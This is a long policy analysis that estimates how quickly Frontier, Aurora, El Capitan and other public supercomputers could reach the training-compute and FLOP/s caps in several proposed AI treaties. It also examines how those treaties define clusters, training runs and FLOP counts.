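*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves only a tenth of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but three-quarters in one of 10^25. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the scale of the runs being compared. Improvements that commercial developers find in huge runs may help the national laboratories less at the scale of AuroraGPT, and many of those improvements are trade secrets anyway.

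DeepSeek-V2 provides some direct evidence of recent gains in training efficiency. It took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but Epoch AI's benchmark-based method, which Epoch calibrated on models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, estimated 4.6 × 10^24. Some of that gap is probably noise in the method, but the method would also overestimate the compute used by an unusually efficient model. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a compute threshold has to come down over time to keep covering the same capabilities. An estimate of Frontier's training time made today would similarly go out of date, even if nobody changed the machine.

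Progress of this kind also limits how long a run is worth doing. On a fixed machine, a team that waits a month before starting loses a month of computing but can use a month's worth of better methods. If the compute needed for a given result halves every h months, the best plan is to wait until the time left is

h ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × h

and then train. With a halving time of 8 months, no run should last longer than about 11.5 months. A team with 3.7 years on Frontier would do better to wait 2.7 years and train for the remainder, which would be worth about four times as much as starting at once. Epoch AI uses a fuller model of the same trade-off that includes improving hardware and growing budgets. Both would favour shorter runs still.

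At 30 per cent utilisation, 11.5 months of training comes to about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP on Frontier, 4.0 × 10^26 on El Capitan and 4.9 × 10^26 on Aurora. Only Aurora could just about complete a run the size of Grok 4's before the method became obsolete. If the halving time were 14 months, the limit would be 20 months, and El Capitan could also complete a run of that size.

### Reinforcement learning

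Total FLOP has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Developers now get much of the improvement in their models from post-training, particularly reinforcement learning. Here the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely.

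In reinforcement learning, most of the computation can go to generating answers. This places different demands on a machine than pretraining does, because groups of nodes can generate answers independently and exchange results only occasionally. That would suit Frontier, whose efficiency dropped sharply when thousands of nodes had to work in sync.

However, the machine has to read the model's parameters from memory again to write each new token, so memory speed often limits generation more than arithmetic does. Utilisation can fall far below the 30 per cent in the table, which would make the formula's times too short. A count of H100-equivalents also becomes less informative. Epoch has developed a separate index that uses memory capacity, memory speed and the links between chips to estimate how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works through long tasks.

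iXBT reports that Nvidia's recent GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200 by that index, although its advantage in peak 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller. If reinforcement learning resembles the workload in the index, commercial clusters with the newest chips are further ahead of the three laboratory machines than their peak speeds suggest. The index is calculated rather than measured, and in a test with an actual model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput.

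### Open-weight models as a starting point

A laboratory can start from an open-weight model instead of pretraining its own. Developers of these models publish the finished parameters, which anyone with enough computer memory can download and modify. The run FLOP in the formula then covers only the added training. Pretraining Llama 3.1 405B would take all of Frontier 102 days at 30 per cent utilisation. Further training with a tenth as much compute would take Frontier 10 days and Aurora less than three.

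Published models already have some of the capabilities that worry supporters of a cap. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by reverse-engineering security patches that had not yet reached users. Running such a model on Frontier would require no training.

The times in the first table are therefore closer to upper limits on how long a laboratory would need to obtain a model of a given ability. The actual time could fall furthest below the limit for older models such as GPT-4, because a laboratory could use a later open-weight model instead. It would be much closer to the limit for a model more capable than any published one, because the laboratory would have to do the remaining training itself and might not know how much was needed.

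## Where the machines stand under each proposed cap

Each of the three machines could reach the strictest proposed limit on a training run, 10^24 FLOP, in less than three days. Reaching the loosest limit, 10^27 FLOP, would take Aurora about two years and Frontier more than seven. Several proposals also set limits in FLOP/s, which are harder to apply because some restrict the hardware that may exist and at least one restricts how fast a finished model may run.

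### The limits in four proposals

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the lowest limits. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23, and require monitoring of runs above 10^22. Two proposals from 2025 would allow far more: *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

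The fourth proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), is less definite. It describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would stop training above a chosen threshold. Its discussion of where to set the threshold gives 10^25 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s as figures that regulatory proposals often cite.

| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
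|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit (FLOP) | 10^24 | 10^25, as an example | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Separate post-training limit (FLOP) | 10^23 | none | none | none |
| Lower line for training (FLOP) | 10^22, monitored | none | 10^25, licensed | 10^25, reported |
| Upper speed limit (FLOP/s) | none | 10^20, as an example | 10^19 | 10^20 |
| Lower speed line (FLOP/s) | 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100s), declared and monitored | none | 10^17, licensed | 10^18, reported |
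| What the speed figures cover | hardware | hardware | ambiguous | a running model |

The figures for Miotti and colleagues come from a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten. That comparison also lists 10^25 FLOP as a strict limit for the Pause Button, meaning a ban, and omits the figure of 10^20 FLOP/s. Koopmanschap co-wrote both the comparison and the original Pause Button paper and may have had a ban in mind, but in that paper's discussion of thresholds, crossing such figures only triggers "higher scrutiny". The Pause Button is therefore not a reliable precedent for a ban at 10^25 FLOP.

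### How long each machine needs to reach the training limits

The formula used for frontier runs also works for caps. El Capitan at 30 per cent utilisation would reach the draft treaty's ban in

10^24 ÷ (4.37 × 10^19 × 0.30) = 7.6 × 10^4 seconds, or 21 hours.

| Limit (FLOP) | Effect | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Draft treaty requires approval and monitoring | 39 minutes | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
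| 10^23 | Draft treaty prohibits post-training | 6.4 hours | 1.7 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 10^24 | Draft treaty prohibits all training | 2.7 days | 17 hours | 21 hours |
| 10^25 | Licensing or reporting in two proposals | 27 days | 7 days | 9 days |
| 10^27 | Ban in two proposals | 7.3 years | 2.0 years | 2.4 years |

Lower utilisation would make little difference. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take about five days on Frontier at 15 per cent utilisation, 26 hours on Aurora at 20 per cent and 25 hours on El Capitan at 25 per cent. These rates are better guides to runs that use the whole of each machine.

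A ban at 10^27 FLOP would have no practical effect on any one of these machines. Even Aurora would complete only about 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP before its training methods became obsolete, or 8.5 × 10^26 if methods improved at the slowest plausible rate. The laboratories would need no exemption from such a ban, though they might have to report runs above 10^25 FLOP or get licenses for them.

The draft treaty's lowest limit, 10^22 FLOP, would affect the laboratories most today. None of the language models they are known to have completed reached 10^24 FLOP, but FORGE, AstroSage, Huginn and both sizes of AuroraGPT exceeded 10^22, so each would have needed approval before training began. The laboratory would have to submit its training code, its training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to approve the run in writing at the facility. On El Capitan,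 any training run that kept the whole machine busy for 15 minutes would need this approval.

The draft would also limit approved runs to techniques on an official whitelist. This would be awkward for research laboratories, which often train models to test new techniques. A whitelist of established methods would probably have excluded Huginn's repeated block of layers. The draft allows inspectors to approve small modifications in advance, but a redesign like the one that followed Huginn's failed attempts would probably need a new application.

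All these limits could change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same capabilities out of reach, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years, which is less than Huginn used. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately, for up to 30 days, if waiting would be a security risk. A longer change needs the consent of both the United States and China.

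Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead have an expert panel revise the threshold regularly. The panel could use broad capability tests and adjust the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models. A laboratory planning a run of several months would want to know whether the threshold in force at the start would still apply at the end.

### Limits on hardware and limits on a running model

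Unlike a hardware limit, a limit on running speed applies only to the operations per second used to produce a model's answers, so it would not restrict a machine that is idle or running a warhead simulation. Both limits are expressed in FLOP/s, so they are easy to confuse in a summary table.

Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s restricts how fast an AI model can run. His essay applies it to the "compute rate of AI model outputs", and an appendix on the essay's website, Keep the Future Human, specifies that the figure is for inference, which means running a trained model. The limit is meant to prevent an AI system from thinking and acting too fast for people to control. None of the three machines could exceed it. If all of Aurora's accelerators ran one model at their full rated speed, they would reach 5.35 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about half the limit.

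Frontier could reach the essay's reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s, which is the peak throughput of about 1,000 H100s. It would cross the threshold if the whole machine ran a single model at 7 per cent of peak, though memory speed might keep it from going much higher.

The 10^20 FLOP/s threshold that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite is for a cluster's capacity, so it applies to hardware. They consider adding memory speed and the bandwidth between chips, which also affect how well a cluster trains models, but conclude that these measures are too complicated and variable for the main trigger and would suit secondary checks better. That choice makes little difference for Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, because all three are below that threshold on arithmetic speed alone.

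The 10^19 FLOP/s limit proposed in *A Narrow Path* is the only upper speed limit that could affect these machines. Koopmanschap and Barten's table lists it in the same row as Aguirre's figure, under processing speed, and does not distinguish limits on hardware from limits on running models. If the limit applies to hardware, all three machines exceed it in 16-bit arithmetic. If it applies to the speed of a running model, whether they exceed it depends on utilisation. At 30 per cent of peak, Frontier would run at 4.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, under the limit, while El Capitan at 1.3 × 10^19 and Aurora at 1.6 × 10^19 would be over it.

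A third possible cap would limit the speed of training. Aurora exceeded 10^19 FLOP/s by 2 per cent on that measure when it trained the weather model AERIS. A treaty that used this figure would have to specify which of the three limits applied.

### How the number format decides the result

If a treaty set a hardware limit of 10^19 FLOP/s without naming a number format, the United States could declare each machine's 64-bit peak, the figure listed in the TOP500, and all three would comply. Another party could use the 16-bit peak and find all three in violation.

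| Peak throughput (FLOP/s) | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 2.8 × 10^18 |
| 16-bit | 1.44 × 10^19 | 5.35 × 10^19 | 4.37 × 10^19 |
| FP8 | no FP8 mode | no FP8 mode | 8.7 × 10^19 |

The 16-bit reading makes more sense for an AI treaty because language-model training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Under it, Frontier could keep about 6,500 of its 9,408 nodes, El Capitan about 2,550 of 11,136, and Aurora about 1,990 of 10,624. Frontier would lose less than a third of its simulation capacity and the other two would lose more than three-quarters, although few of their simulations use 16-bit arithmetic.

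A limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would be less sensitive to the choice of number format, but El Capitan's FP8 peak is 87 per cent of that limit. The maker's figure with sparsity is twice as high and would put the machine well over the limit.

Scher and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining an H100-equivalent in two ways. One is the familiar 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16. The other is Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure from US export controls that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number:

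TPP = speed in trillion FLOP/s × bits per number.

An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. Its score is the same in FP8, because it runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. A Frontier accelerator scores 383 × 16 = 6,128, or 39 per cent of an H100's score. Under this definition, Frontier is therefore equivalent to 14,600 H100s even if commercial developers train in 8 bits. Simply counting 8-bit operations would halve that figure. The formula also excludes sparsity.

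But TPP can still vary with the format. The same Frontier accelerator scores only 47.9 × 64 = 3,066 at its listed FP64 speed, so the treaty would have to specify that the highest score counts. The figure 15,824 also appears twice in the draft, once as the TPP of a single H100 and once as the combined speed of 16 H100s in trillion FLOP/s. The two match only because the format has 16 bits and the limit is 16 chips. Confusing them would make the limit wrong by a factor of 16.

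### The draft treaty's cluster definition

The draft treaty calls any group of chips above its hardware limit a "covered chip cluster". A group qualifies if its combined throughput exceeds that of 16 H100s, or if its accelerators have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. The chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the links between separate servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a job together. The last example in the definition is "every supercomputer".

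Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan would qualify as covered clusters even without the example. They have between 900 and 3,400 times the throughput of 16 H100s, and a single Slingshot link carries 200 gigabits per second, eight times the network limit. Even a small part of each machine would qualify.

| | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes needed to exceed 16 H100s in throughput | 11 | 4 | 5 |
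| Nodes needed to exceed 1,280 GB of accelerator memory | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Share of the machine's nodes, by the memory test | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.03% |

The memory test is much stricter for Frontier than the throughput test. Three of its nodes together have 1,536 gigabytes of accelerator memory but less throughput than five H100s. At 30 per cent utilisation, they would need about 12 weeks to reach even the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

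Scher and colleagues included the memory test to prevent illicit distributed training. A group evading the treaty could split its chips among many sites, each just below the throughput limit, train a copy of the model at each site and occasionally combine the results over ordinary internet links. Each site would need enough memory for its copy, so a memory limit restricts the size of the model. Without that limit, chips like Frontier's, which have a lot of memory for their speed, would suit this kind of evasion well.

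An earlier version of the treaty has no memory test. It appears on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, which argues for halting the development of superintelligence. Under that version, a university that bought ten retired Frontier nodes could keep them all without declaring them, while under the later draft it could keep only two undeclared. According to the website, even 16 H100s is twice the level the book describes as clearly safe, and Scher and colleagues suggest the limit might have to fall to eight.

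The draft's definition of an AI chip may include hardware that was designed for another purpose but can effectively be used for AI. This addresses an objection a laboratory might raise, that its accelerators are not AI chips because AMD and Intel designed them largely for simulation. The accompanying notes also require monitoring of any large enough cluster that could train or run AI. Language models have already been trained on Frontier and Aurora, so the accelerators in those two machines would count as AI chips.

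Once a cluster qualifies, its owner's government has 120 days to register it. The register must list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them, and it must be updated at least every 90 days. Broken and surplus chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Frontier's operators would therefore have to account for their spare accelerators and every failed one they had replaced.

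Another provision of the draft calls on governments to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computer hardware, because mixing them makes it harder to check what the AI chips are doing. El Capitan fits this provision badly because its CPU cores and GPUs share the same packages and can't be separated. However, the draft only requires that parties "aim to avoid" such mixtures, which would leave room for an exception.

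### What counts as a training run

The draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters by a gradient-based method or another form of search or learning. Simulating an exploding star or an ageing warhead doesn't optimise an AI's parameters, so it isn't a training run.

Fitting a scientific AI model such as AERIS counts as training, even if the model doesn't generate text. So does fitting the small AI model in El Capitan's ICECap project, although that probably took far less than 10^22 FLOP. The draft would let its technical body exempt activities it considers safe, but without an exemption a weather model would face the same limits as a chatbot.

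Some ordinary scientific work falls between the two. Weather centres adjust the starting conditions of a forecast until it matches recent observations, and many do this with gradients. Nuclear engineers adjust uncertain constants in a reactor code to match experiments. Whether the numbers these programs optimise are an "AI's parameters" depends on the definition of AI, which includes systems that "learn from experience and improve performance". Scher and colleagues admit that this definition may be too broad. A supercomputer centre would want a clearer answer before continuing such work under a treaty.

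The definition also includes large searches for good settings if the trials update a model's parameters. Dash and colleagues tried many combinations of settings for their 175-billion-parameter model on Frontier, and most developers do something similar. A laboratory that stayed under 10^22 FLOP in its final run could still exceed that limit once inspectors counted the trials.

### Rules for counting FLOP

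Two laboratories could report different totals for the same training, so the counting rule matters most for runs close to a limit. The draft treaty counts FP16-equivalent operations or actual operations in the format used, whichever is higher.

The first half of the rule prevents a developer from lowering the count by using longer numbers. The draft does not define "equivalent", but if it weights operations by their bits, as TPP does, one FP64 operation counts as four. A scientific model that took 3 × 10^21 operations in FP64 would then count as 1.2 × 10^22 and need approval. Under the second half, which covers shorter numbers, an FP8 operation counts as a full operation rather than half of one. El Capitan is twice as fast in FP8, so it could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 11 hours instead of 21.

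The draft bases the total on the operations actually done, which rules out 6 × parameters × tokens as the legal measure. The difference can decide whether a run is legal. By the rule of thumb, the 25.5-day run that Singh and colleagues projected for an 80-billion-parameter model needs 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the ban. But with the recalculated results included, the hardware would perform

5.71 × 10^17 × 2.2 × 10^6 seconds = 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP,

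which is above it. A team could make the run legal by storing those results instead, if it had enough memory.

When it counts post-training compute, the draft treaty excludes the compute that someone else used to make the original model. Any training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, which has its own limit of 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose this approach because between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the parameters of many of them. A treaty can't recall those models, but it can prohibit large changes to them.

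Aguirre's limit covers the total compute that goes into a model's output, and the natural reading includes the original training. The two rules give opposite results for the experiment in which Singh and colleagues trained Meta's 405-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles:

| | FLOP counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty: new training only | 6 × 10^19 | No approval or monitoring |
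| Aguirre: total behind the model | about 4 × 10^25 | Above the reporting line of 10^25 |

AstroSage's 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP of new training on Frontier, by contrast, would need approval under the draft treaty, but its total including the original model's training, about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, is below Aguirre's reporting line. Which rule would create more paperwork for a laboratory that mostly modifies published models therefore depends on how large the original models were and how much the laboratory changed them.

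### The revoked American threshold

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the first working compute threshold anywhere, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and owners to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, but it prohibited neither. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

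At 30 per cent utilisation, Aurora would have needed 72 days to reach 10^26 operations, El Capitan 88 and Frontier 268. Each machine was below the cluster threshold in floating-point arithmetic. Their combined 16-bit peak of 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s is slightly above it, but the order counted only machines in a single data centre.

Aurora was a borderline case because the order counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones. Intel rates Aurora's accelerators as twice as fast on 8-bit integers as in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives the machine a total of about 1.07 × 10^20 operations per second. Whether Aurora had to be reported would have depended on whether 8-bit integer arithmetic counted as training capacity, since developers use it mainly to run models.

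In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that, according to Pistillo and colleagues, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It set separate thresholds for fine-tuning such a model, at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. The governor vetoed the bill. A cost test would be hard to apply to Frontier or Aurora, where researchers who publish their results pay nothing for their computing time.

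## Other supercomputers that would claim the same exemption

If a treaty exempted Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan by category, such as government-owned supercomputers for science or weapons simulation, many other machines would qualify. Argonne plans one with more than twice the AI throughput of those three together. A public supercomputer in Switzerland has already trained a language model using about six times the FLOP that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow. China has at least two exascale machines and would expect the same treatment for them.

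### Newer machines at the US laboratories

In October 2025 the Energy Department announced that Nvidia and the software company Oracle would help it build two machines, Equinox and Solstice, at Argonne. Equinox is to have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Solstice 100,000 (U.S. Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, 2025). AI training is a stated purpose of both, since researchers are to "develop and train new frontier models" on them.

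The advertised speed needs converting before a drafter can use it. NVIDIA (2025) gave 2,200 exaflops for the two machines combined, and Tom's Hardware identified these as FP4 operations. Divided among 110,000 chips, that is 20 quadrillion FLOP/s each, eight times a Blackwell chip's 16-bit peak of about 2.5 quadrillion. The shorter number format explains a factor of four, and the remaining factor of two is presumably sparsity. At the 16-bit peak, Solstice would have

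100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 253,000 H100-equivalents.

| Machine | Status in early December 2026 | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux (Oak Ridge) | Open since November | about 4,030 | 10,000 | 3.9 days | 10.6 years |
| Equinox (Argonne) | Announced for the first half of 2026 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 37 hours | 4.2 years |
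| Solstice (Argonne) | Planned | 100,000 | 253,000 | 3.7 hours | 5 months |
| Aurora, for comparison | Open since January 2025 | 63,744 | 54,000 | 17 hours | 2.0 years |

At 30 per cent utilisation, Solstice could reach 10^27 FLOP, the threshold of the loosest proposed ban, in five months. Its peak performance would be two and a half times the 10^20 FLOP/s threshold that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite for clusters, and it would have about as many GPUs as OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. The argument that laboratory machines are too small to matter under a loose cap therefore doesn't apply to Solstice.

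Neither Argonne machine appears to be running yet. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the laboratory was still looking for private partners for a centre with 100,000 GPUs, with Nvidia as the main supplier. The site, the size and the supplier match Solstice, so this may be the same project with a new financing plan. Argonne expects the first phase to need at least $6 billion of private money over 18 months, and it asked companies whether they want to reserve some of the capacity.

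An exemption for government laboratories could also cover work that companies do on the laboratories' machines. The Energy Department describes its new partnerships as sharing computing power between government and industry, and Nvidia's announcement lists "industry investments and use cases" as part of Solstice. A company that paid for much of the machine would presumably run its own work there.

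Lux already works this way. AMD supplied its chips and part of its funding. About half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year will go to the government's science programme and the rest to AMD, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) describes AMD's half as up for sale. With eight accelerators per node and 30 per cent utilisation, a year of AMD's share comes to

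1.75 × 10^6 node-hours × 8 × 3,600 seconds × 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.30 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta used about the same amount of compute to train Llama 3.1 405B. So even on a laboratory machine smaller than Frontier, the commercial share is enough for a training run many times larger than the strictest cap would allow.

The other half goes to the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order. It has 297 projects in its first-year group, according to TechRadar. Of the three Lux projects that AMD has named, one plans to design fusion power plants with AI agents and another forecasts river flow and temperature as far as years ahead. The third is a "foundation model factory" that will produce custom AI models for materials and manufacturing, so training is part of its normal work. The department has also begun to call AI "Super Intelligence", which is awkward because it would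 be seeking an exemption for the machine from a treaty against artificial superintelligence.

The department has further machines on order:

- Discovery, Oak Ridge's next leading supercomputer, is due in 2028.
- Doudna, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. The department announced it in May 2025 for simulation and AI training, with delivery planned for late 2026.
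- Mission and Vision, at Los Alamos in New Mexico, should be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028. Bennet (2026), in *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, links them to the Genesis Mission and describes a platform for both conventional simulation and AI agents.
- Janus and Tara, two smaller systems at Argonne, are for AI training and inference, according to HPE, which is building them.

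Accelerator counts for these machines do not appear to be public, so their H100-equivalents are unknown. Mission raises the same difficulty as El Capitan because NNSA wants it for classified weapons work. A treaty that exempted El Capitan by name would need a separate decision on Mission about a year later, while one that exempted "nuclear-weapons simulation machines" would cover Mission automatically, whatever its size.

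Older supercomputers can also train general-purpose language models. Before Frontier, Oak Ridge's main supercomputer was Summit, which had 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips, or about 3,500 H100-equivalents. *RedPajama* (2024) describes two such models trained on Summit, one with 3 billion parameters trained on 800 billion tokens and one with 7 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. The larger took about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, more than the draft treaty would allow without approval. The developers were reproducing Meta's LLaMA models rather than building a tool for physics or chemistry. They had to lower the learning rate because V100s can't use BF16, a format that keeps training stable, but still finished both models.

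### Apertus on Switzerland's Alps

Apertus is the strongest evidence that a public supercomputer centre can train a model above the strictest cap. This multilingual language model has 70 billion parameters, and a smaller version has 8 billion. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 with the training code and details of the data. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes how the centre prepared its supercomputer for the training.

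The main part of Alps has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each containing an H100-class GPU, so it has about 10,800 H100-equivalents, fewer than Frontier. The final run for the larger model took roughly three months and used over 6 million GPU-hours, with up to 4,096 chips running at a time. It used an average of about 2,800 chips, a quarter of those in this part of the machine.

At the reported speed of 723 tokens per second per chip, 6 million GPU-hours would process 15.6 trillion tokens. The prepared text took up 63 terabytes on disk, which is about the same number of tokens if each takes four bytes. Some of the hours must have gone to restarts, so 15 trillion is a reasonable round figure:

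6 × 7 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is 37 times as much compute as Huginn's training used on Frontier. The draft treaty would prohibit this training run. If the 8-billion-parameter version was trained on the same text, the treaty would allow it only with approval and monitoring. Proposals with a reporting or licensing threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not affect either model.

The same speed implies that each chip did about 304 trillion useful operations per second, or 31 per cent of its peak. Singh and colleagues had obtained 27 per cent in a short test on 4,096 of Alps's chips. The Apertus figure therefore supports the 30 per cent utilisation assumed for the American machines, and it comes from a completed run rather than a short test. Alps has the same type of network as those machines but different chips and software.

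Reaching that speed took months of repairs. Coles and colleagues found that many problems appeared only when thousands of chips worked together:

| Problem | Fix |
|---|---|
| Short control messages waited behind heavy data traffic on the network | Engineers moved the messages to their own traffic class |
| A flaw in the operating system crashed nodes during long jobs | Engineers patched the Nvidia driver to avoid it |
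| Cached files filled GPU memory and left too little for training | The centre cleared the caches before each job and rejected nodes with less than 90 per cent of GPU memory free |
| Nvidia's compiler failed often enough to make large jobs almost certain to crash at the start | The team packaged a newer version with its software |
| Other users' jobs slowed access to the training text | The team moved the text to faster flash storage |
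| The chips exchanged many small messages, each with a fixed delay | The team combined them into fewer, larger ones |

A fix for the operating-system flaw was published in 2022, but the newest version the centre had approved for Alps still lacked it. A storm also interrupted the machine's lake-water cooling. To limit the damage from failures, the software saved the model every 250 steps and kept training while it wrote the copy to disk.

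Post-training had its own problems. In reinforcement learning, several programs on each node picked network ports at random and sometimes chose the same one. The chance of a collision was only about 0.6 per cent at small scale. If each of 256 nodes has that chance, the probability that at least one fails is

1 − 0.994^256 ≈ 79 per cent,

close to the 78 per cent that Coles and colleagues report.

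These difficulties offer a drafter limited reassurance, because the next laboratory can start with the solutions. The network fix is already in the public version of the communication software, the training recipes are public, and Coles and colleagues offer their account as a blueprint for other centres. The Apertus project took roughly eight months and needed specialists from the centre, Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. That effort is therefore an upper estimate of what a laboratory with comparable hardware would need for a similar run.

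Alps also shows why it would be hard to exempt only the simulation part of a machine. Its operators divide it into separate platforms for simulation, weather forecasting and machine learning, but the division exists only in software. Staff can move nodes between platforms by relabelling and reconfiguring them, as they did during the Apertus run to meet the release date. Nodes exempted for simulation could therefore be training a language model a day later.

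### Other public machines in Europe and Japan

Alps has trained an unusually large model for a public machine, but several others have trained language models above the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

| Model | Machine | H100-equivalents | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Alps (Switzerland) | 10,800 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
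| Poro | LUMI (Finland) | 4,600 | 34 billion | 1 trillion | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| Lucie | Jean Zay (France), H100 section | 1,500 | 7 billion | 2.3 trillion | 9.7 × 10^22 |
| Fugaku-LLM | Fugaku (Japan) | about 2,000 | 13 billion | 380 billion | 3.0 × 10^22 |

LUMI has about a third as many accelerators as Frontier, but training Poro, a model for Finnish, English and computer code, on LUMI took slightly more computation than training Huginn on Frontier. Fugaku has no accelerators. Its CPUs do 16-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 64-bit, which is enough to train a small language model, but the whole machine, with nearly 159,000 nodes, has only a seventh of Frontier's 16-bit throughput.

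An inspector who estimated the French run's training compute from chip-hours would overstate it by a wide margin. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports 574,564 H100-hours over about three months. At 30 per cent utilisation, those hours would amount to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the estimate from parameters and tokens. Either the training used the chips very inefficiently or the total includes tests and failed attempts.

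JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, is Europe's first exascale machine and has about 24,000 of the Nvidia chips used in Alps. The centre's best-known language model, Teuken-7B, was trained on JUPITER's predecessor, JUWELS Booster. *Training LLMs on HPC Systems* (2025) reports that OpenGPT-X, the project behind the model, applied for computing time every year in a peer-reviewed national competition. That competition is much like INCITE, which awards time on Frontier and Aurora. If peer review of scientific projects qualified a machine for exemption, JUPITER would have as good a claim as either of them.

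Some European machines are intended for industrial customers as well as researchers from the start. HPE is building HammerHAI in Stuttgart with public money, under a European Union programme of "AI factories", to serve researchers and companies, including start-ups. It could train AI models as well as run simulations. An exemption for publicly funded machines would cover HammerHAI, but one that required scientific use would leave open how much commercial work it could do before losing the exemption.

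### China's exascale machines

China has led the TOP500 since June 2026 with LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen. Its lead in 64-bit arithmetic doesn't carry over to AI. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives a 16-bit peak of 482.4 trillion FLOP/s per node. Across 22,680 nodes, that comes to 1.09 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 11,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of El Capitan's total. Experts told Reuters that the result may reflect China's wish to show self-sufficiency more than its standing in AI (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, 2026).

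LineShine would still need an exemption under the draft treaty. At 30 per cent utilisation, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in three and a half days, if software could achieve that utilisation on its unusual processors, which are CPUs with built-in matrix circuits. An exemption or a cap that counted only "accelerators" would therefore count none of LineShine's computing capacity.

The number format used to measure LineShine would also matter. Each of its nodes does 8-bit integer operations four times as fast as 16-bit floating-point ones, while on most chips they are only twice as fast. Under the export-control measure that multiplies speed by bits per number, LineShine would count as 11,000 H100s in 16-bit floating point and about 20,000 in 8-bit integers.

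LineShine's operators present it as more than a simulation system. Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) lists large-model inference among its uses, and Dongarra reports that it also supports AI training. Several of its applications combine AI with simulation, so stopping the AI part would also stop much of the science. In a search through 10 trillion possible drug compounds, for example, an AI model proposes candidates and simulations check some of them.

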